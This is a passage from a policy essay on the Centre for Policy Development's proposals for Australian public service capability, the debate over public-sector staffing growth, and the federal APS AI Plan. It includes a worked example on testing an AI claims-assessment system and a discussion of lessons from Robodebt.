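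Other causes are easier to trace. After the 2022 election, two members of the Thodey panel took charge of the APS, Glyn Davis as secretary of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and Gordon de Brouwer as Public Service Commissioner. They had helped write the review's recommendations and needed little prompting from a think tank to act on them. In 2023 it emerged that the consultancy PwC had used confidential government tax plans to win business, and after that few politicians wanted to defend consultants.

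CPD's visible contribution is small by comparison. It consists of a footnote and a lecture in the Thodey report, and polling that a federal reform document later cited. CPD may have had more influence in private, especially through Moran, who knew most of the people involved. It probably helped to keep reform under discussion between 2014 and 2021, when federal governments had little interest in it. But no reform clearly depended on CPD, and the government has not adopted the Net Public Impact Test.

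### Has the service grown too much?

The free-market Institute of Public Affairs (IPA) thinks the government has gone badly wrong. Its latest research note covers the growth in federal public sector headcount and wages since 2022. The economist Leith van Onselen reported on the note in *Albo turns public service into make-work program* (MacroBusiness, 4 December 2026) and described the public service as bloated. He added that public spending had reached 28.3 per cent of GDP, about as high as during the pandemic, although that figure covers far more than the APS.

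The Institute of Public Affairs (IPA) has been making this case for some time. Its figures, published in The Nightly's *Australian employment data reveals ballooning rate of bureaucrats*, show growth of 21.3 per cent between 2022 and 2025 under Anthony Albanese, the Labor prime minister, compared with 11.7 per cent under Scott Morrison. In *Bureaucrats grow at double rate of population*, the IPA's Kevin You accepted that frontline jobs are needed but called many of the others counterproductive. His count of 2.6 million public employees needs some care because it includes state teachers and nurses. Clark's *Red tape army*, also from the IPA, looked only at the federal government and forecast that more than half of its civilian staff would be doing regulatory work by 2026. It also forecast that the environment and energy portfolio's regulatory staff would grow by 72 per cent in three years,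 though such totals depend heavily on which jobs count as regulation.

An opinion piece in The New Daily (2025) questioned whether the APS was really bloated and gave its official headcount for June 2025 as 198,529. The government replies that the starting headcount was artificially low because agencies under the cap hid much of their workforce in contracts.

This reply explains only part of the growth. According to the Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 4* for 2026–27, the government has created more than 13,000 roles since October 2022 to replace outsourced work, just under a third of the increase in staffing. That leaves more than 26,000 new positions for other purposes. Some will be for new programs or to clear backlogs, and ministers have to defend those on their merits.

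CPD's argument supports bringing back in-house the work the government was already paying for, but it can't settle how much regulation Australia needs. A reader could accept everything CPD says about consultants and still agree with the IPA that the government has hired too many regulators.

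## What do CPD's proposals imply for governing new technology?

CPD has written far less about technology than about consultants. Its fullest treatment is Shuetrim (2016), *Submission to the Productivity Commission's Data Availability and Use public inquiry*, written in July 2016 for an inquiry into how Australia could make better use of the information that governments and companies hold. The submission proposes that people be able to get their own records from banks, utilities, doctors and agencies in a form that software can read. A household could then check its power bill or compare suppliers. Refugees could choose to send their health and work history ahead to the organisation that would meet them at the airport.

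Shuetrim, a member of CPD's research committee, left much of this system to the market. Organisations could choose their own data formats, and private firms could charge customers to interpret the data. But he wanted the government to own and run the part that verifies people's identities. The government would check each person once, about as carefully as it does for a passport, and issue an electronic identity that works everywhere. He argued that government has no control over how well private companies verify their users, and that many people already worry about how much those companies know. Sharing would be opt-in, and people would get a notice whenever someone looked at their data.

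This is close to CPD's view of employment services, where it accepts a market as long as government keeps some essential functions. It also assumes that the APS can run a secure identity system, which is a lot to ask of a service that CPD thought was losing its specialists.

Shuetrim also described how public bodies lose technology they already own. The Australian Museum once ran an online forum that he considered the world's leading resource for identifying sea slugs. It was fairly cheap, but the museum stopped funding it, and the ownership of its material was too unclear for anyone else to salvage it. The problem was a lack of money for upkeep after launch, rather than outsourcing, and he saw the same pattern in museums' mobile field guides.

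In 2018 CPD accepted that consultants could bring in technical advances if they passed the knowledge on. By 2021 it was warier of the technology itself, telling the Senate committee that digital services could improve delivery but were "no substitute for personal engagement". It thought relying on them too heavily made life harder for disadvantaged people and made government less attentive to how its programs affect people. The second concern is similar to its case against outsourcing. CPD gave no figures to support either concern.

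CPD appears to have published no study of artificial intelligence (AI). AI gets only a passing mention, alongside renewable energy, in a list of outside trends in CPD's *Sixth Wellbeing Government Roundtable* (2025), a briefing pack for senior officials.

### Local staff and professional judgement

Two of CPD's broader proposals are more useful for governing new technology. CPD's *Blueprint for Regional and Community Job Deals* (2020) appeared after the number of people in the federal employment system had more than doubled in eight months, to 1.39 million. It proposed up to 20 regional deals and, within them, up to 300 community deals over three years. In each region, a taskforce of about ten local leaders would set goals, with five or six support staff and some officials on loan from federal and state departments. In each community, a "backbone" organisation such as the local council would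 coordinate employment providers, trainers and support services. Funders would be strict about results but let local people choose the methods.

The council in Wyndham, west of Melbourne, was already doing this for refugees, and had two positions for working with employers.

Software has a limited role in this scheme. Job boards and predictive matching, which suggests vacancies based on a person's record, would serve people with simpler needs, while everyone else would get more intensive help. That division is sensible, but someone has to decide whose needs are simple. A man sleeping in his car may fill in an online form well, and a system that sorts people by their answers could send him to the job board instead of intensive help.

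CPD put the cost at between $492 million and $5.9 billion, depending largely on wage subsidies. Both figures exclude specialist employment, training and personal support services, which the most disadvantaged jobseekers are likely to need. The blueprint also involves fewer public servants than CPD implied in 2021, when it cited the blueprint as a model of public capability at local level. A backbone does not have to be a government body, and in Logan, Queensland, a university hosts the team.

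The Centre for Policy Development's *Embedding Progress* is about how whole governments make decisions. Toby Phillips, Cressida Gaukroger and Esther Koh interviewed public servants who had worked on wellbeing reforms in Australia and abroad, and drew six principles from what they learned:

- Set goals for the whole of government, so that everyone knows what they are working towards.
- Check that one department's work does not undermine another's.
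- Pay attention to the people who make decisions, including their incentives and their authority to act.
- Move beyond numbers.
- Design tools that are easy to use, and help staff to adopt them.
- Spend enough on putting a reform into practice.

CPD warns that "data alone is not enough to drive better decision-making" and that governments also need the discretion of experienced staff and sensitivity to context. It still sees a role for data, since its 13 recommendations include a central record of missing evidence and compulsory evaluation of new policies above a certain size. It also wants governments to judge and reward senior officials by their progress towards shared goals, and to give junior staff more ways to put forward ideas. Budget rules, it argues, should count well-supported savings that a policy brings to other departments.

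Interviews are a reasonable way to learn how the people involved experienced a reform, but they can't measure how much each feature mattered. According to the Centre for Policy Development's *Effectiveness, not just efficiency, should be focus of next government*, transformational change requires all 13 recommendations. This makes the advice hard to test, because if a government adopts nine of them and nothing improves, CPD can attribute the failure to the four it left out.

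### The government's AI plan

The APS's first long-term insights briefing, in October 2023, examined how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services, according to APS Reform. The APS AI Plan followed on 12 November 2025, when the finance minister announced it with 15 initiatives and $225.2 million over four years. The Department of Finance's *Estimates Brief* (2026), written for a parliamentary hearing, gives the plan's funding and its progress by May 2026.

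| Purpose | Funding | Progress by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI platform and GovAI Chat | $166.4 million | Trial for up to 5,000 staff began in April |
| Central team to speed up adoption | $28.9 million | Started work in January |
| Training and workforce planning | $22.1 million | More than 19,000 staff had finished the basic course |
| Governance, including the AI Review Committee | $7.7 million | Committee had no formal members yet |

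Nearly three-quarters of the money is for the platform, and about a tenth is for training and workforce planning. About a tenth of APS staff had finished the basic course. Agencies had until December 2026 to introduce mandatory training for all staff, though they could use courses other than the basic one.

Through GovAI, agencies can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, all running on computers in Australia. Agencies connect through a single government gateway instead of negotiating with each company, which should also make it easier to switch models. GovAI Chat, an assistant for public servants, was due to expand to as many as 20,000 people in mid-2026.

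Departments and similar agencies also had to appoint a chief AI officer by 30 June 2026. By 22 May, 37 of the 104 had done so. The chief AI officer promotes the use of AI, while a separate "accountable official" makes sure the agency follows the rules. The Digital Transformation Agency's *People*, a chapter of the plan, allows a small agency to give both jobs to one person, who would then have to oversee the AI use they promote. The Digital Transformation Agency also hopes the central team could help bring core work back into the public service, which CPD has wanted for years.

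The AI Review Committee will advise agencies on high-risk uses of AI, but they can ignore its advice. Under the timetable in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, it is due to examine one or two projects in late 2026 and every high-risk case by early 2027. Firms on the government's main panels for consultants and contractors must now disclose any AI they plan to use.

In July 2026 the government also announced an Office of AI to coordinate the national response, as reported in The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026).

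It is still hard for outsiders to see how agencies use AI. Since February 2025, agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of it. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson 2026) reports that researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society searched for these statements, first as a member of the public might and then with official lists of agencies. They found none for 30 bodies that the requirement might cover, although the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of those bodies exempt. Very few statements had a clear, direct link, and some agencies that used AI had left out required details.

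The researchers recommended publishing all the statements in one place, listing exactly which agencies the policy binds, and considering consequences for those that don't comply. Johnson also reported that the government had spent almost $200,000 finding experts for an AI advisory body, then scrapped the body.

### Buying a system to assess claims

CPD has no published position on using AI to assess claims, so this example applies its reasoning about outsourcing instead. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year for a disability payment. It buys a system that reads the medical reports and recommends whether to accept each claim, and a public servant makes the final decision.

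The agency needs to be able to test the system without relying on the company that sells it. Suppose the company reports that 95 per cent of the recommendations are right. Of the 100,000 claims, 90,000 are straightforward, and the system gets 98 per cent of those right. The other 10,000 involve several illnesses or poor records, and it gets only 70 per cent right. It therefore makes 1,800 mistakes on the easy claims and 3,000 on the hard ones. The company's figure is accurate, but more than 60 per cent of the mistakes affect a tenth of the claimants. An official who has assessed claims would probably ask about the hard ones separately, but a contract manager who has never done the work might accept the single figure.

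One way to check is to have experienced assessors decide a random sample of claims before seeing the recommendation. This resembles CPD's idea of a public benchmark for private providers.

An agency can lose knowledge even if it builds the system itself. Assessors who always see the recommendation first may get into the habit of agreeing with it, and new staff may never learn to assess a claim unaided. After ten years, the agency could look like the employment department after the CES closed. The random sample would help keep staff in practice. If the agency buys the system, it should also own the test claims and the record of every change, and its staff should be able to repeat the tests, in keeping with CPD's call for measurable skills transfer.

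A supplier can also stop providing its service. In 2018 the Centre for Policy Development called the collapse of Carillion, a large British outsourcing company, a "salutary lesson" for Australia. If an AI supplier fails or withdraws its model, claimants will still need their payments the next week.

If the system makes a mistake, the agency could blame the model, the supplier could blame the agency's old records, and the minister could blame both. To prevent this, a named official would have to answer for the decisions and be able to explain each refusal in terms that a claimant can dispute. A public servant's sign-off is a weak safeguard if that person has only four minutes for each claim. CPD's Net Public Impact Test would add an independent, published assessment before the purchase. The AI Review Committee is the closest equivalent in the government's plan, but it only advises the agency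 and can't stop the purchase.

Services Australia, which pays most federal benefits, is aware of some of these problems. Its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) has six priorities, including human-led initiatives and better staff skills. The agency has good reason to be careful, because it ran Robodebt when it was called the Department of Human Services.

Robodebt was an automated scheme that raised welfare debts against hundreds of thousands of people, mostly between 2016 and 2019. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months without work, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The scheme could therefore raise a debt against someone who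 had reported everything truthfully, and that person then had to prove the mistake, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Robodebt supports CPD's warning about replacing personal contact with digital systems, because the automation removed much of the checking that staff had done. But it is a poor example for CPD's argument about outsourcing. A government department ran the scheme, and the APS had the knowledge it needed. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, and senior people did not act on the warning.

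Others have drawn different lessons from Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission links it to the importance of integrity and frank advice, while the economic think tank CEDA (2023) treats it as a warning about poor or missing evaluation. *Embedding Progress* is more relevant to both lessons than CPD's work on consultants, because it deals with officials' incentives and calls for evaluation. In its 2025 briefing pack, CPD also suggested giving public servants incentives to "challenge the system".

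An error in an AI system could be harder to find than the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging, which anyone could check with payslips and a calculator. A claimant can't work out by hand why a model misread a medical report.

### Where the reasoning may fail

Testing an AI system properly takes people who understand both the technology and the payment, and they are scarce. There are 178 federal bodies, according to the Department of Finance's brief. If each wanted five AI specialists, the government would have to find 890, and AI companies can pay the best of them far more than APS salary scales allow. A smaller central team could work across agencies, but its members would know little about disability claims. Consultants may be the only realistic choice for some of this work.

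Skills transfer also has limits, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how to build the most advanced AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to teach an agency how to train one, and the agency could not afford to train one even if they did.

Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported that local technology companies and AI experts had told a Senate committee that Australia should develop its own AI instead. They wanted the government to buy from Australian companies, even if it had to bypass free trade agreements. The companies would gain from this. A local supplier might be easier to hold to account, but an agency that can't test an American system won't be able to test an Australian one either.

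However, an agency may not need to know how to build a model. It can learn how a system handles the agency's own claims without knowing how the company trained it, much as an airline can learn to fly a plane safely without being able to design one. CPD's argument is strongest for this practical knowledge, although that knowledge goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model.

Keeping staff in practice could also harm claimants. If the system becomes clearly better than the assessors, claimants in the random sample will get worse decisions than everyone else. The agency could avoid most of this by comparing the assessor's answer with the system's before it sends out a decision, and having a second assessor look at any claim on which they differ. That would reduce the savings that were probably the reason for buying the system.
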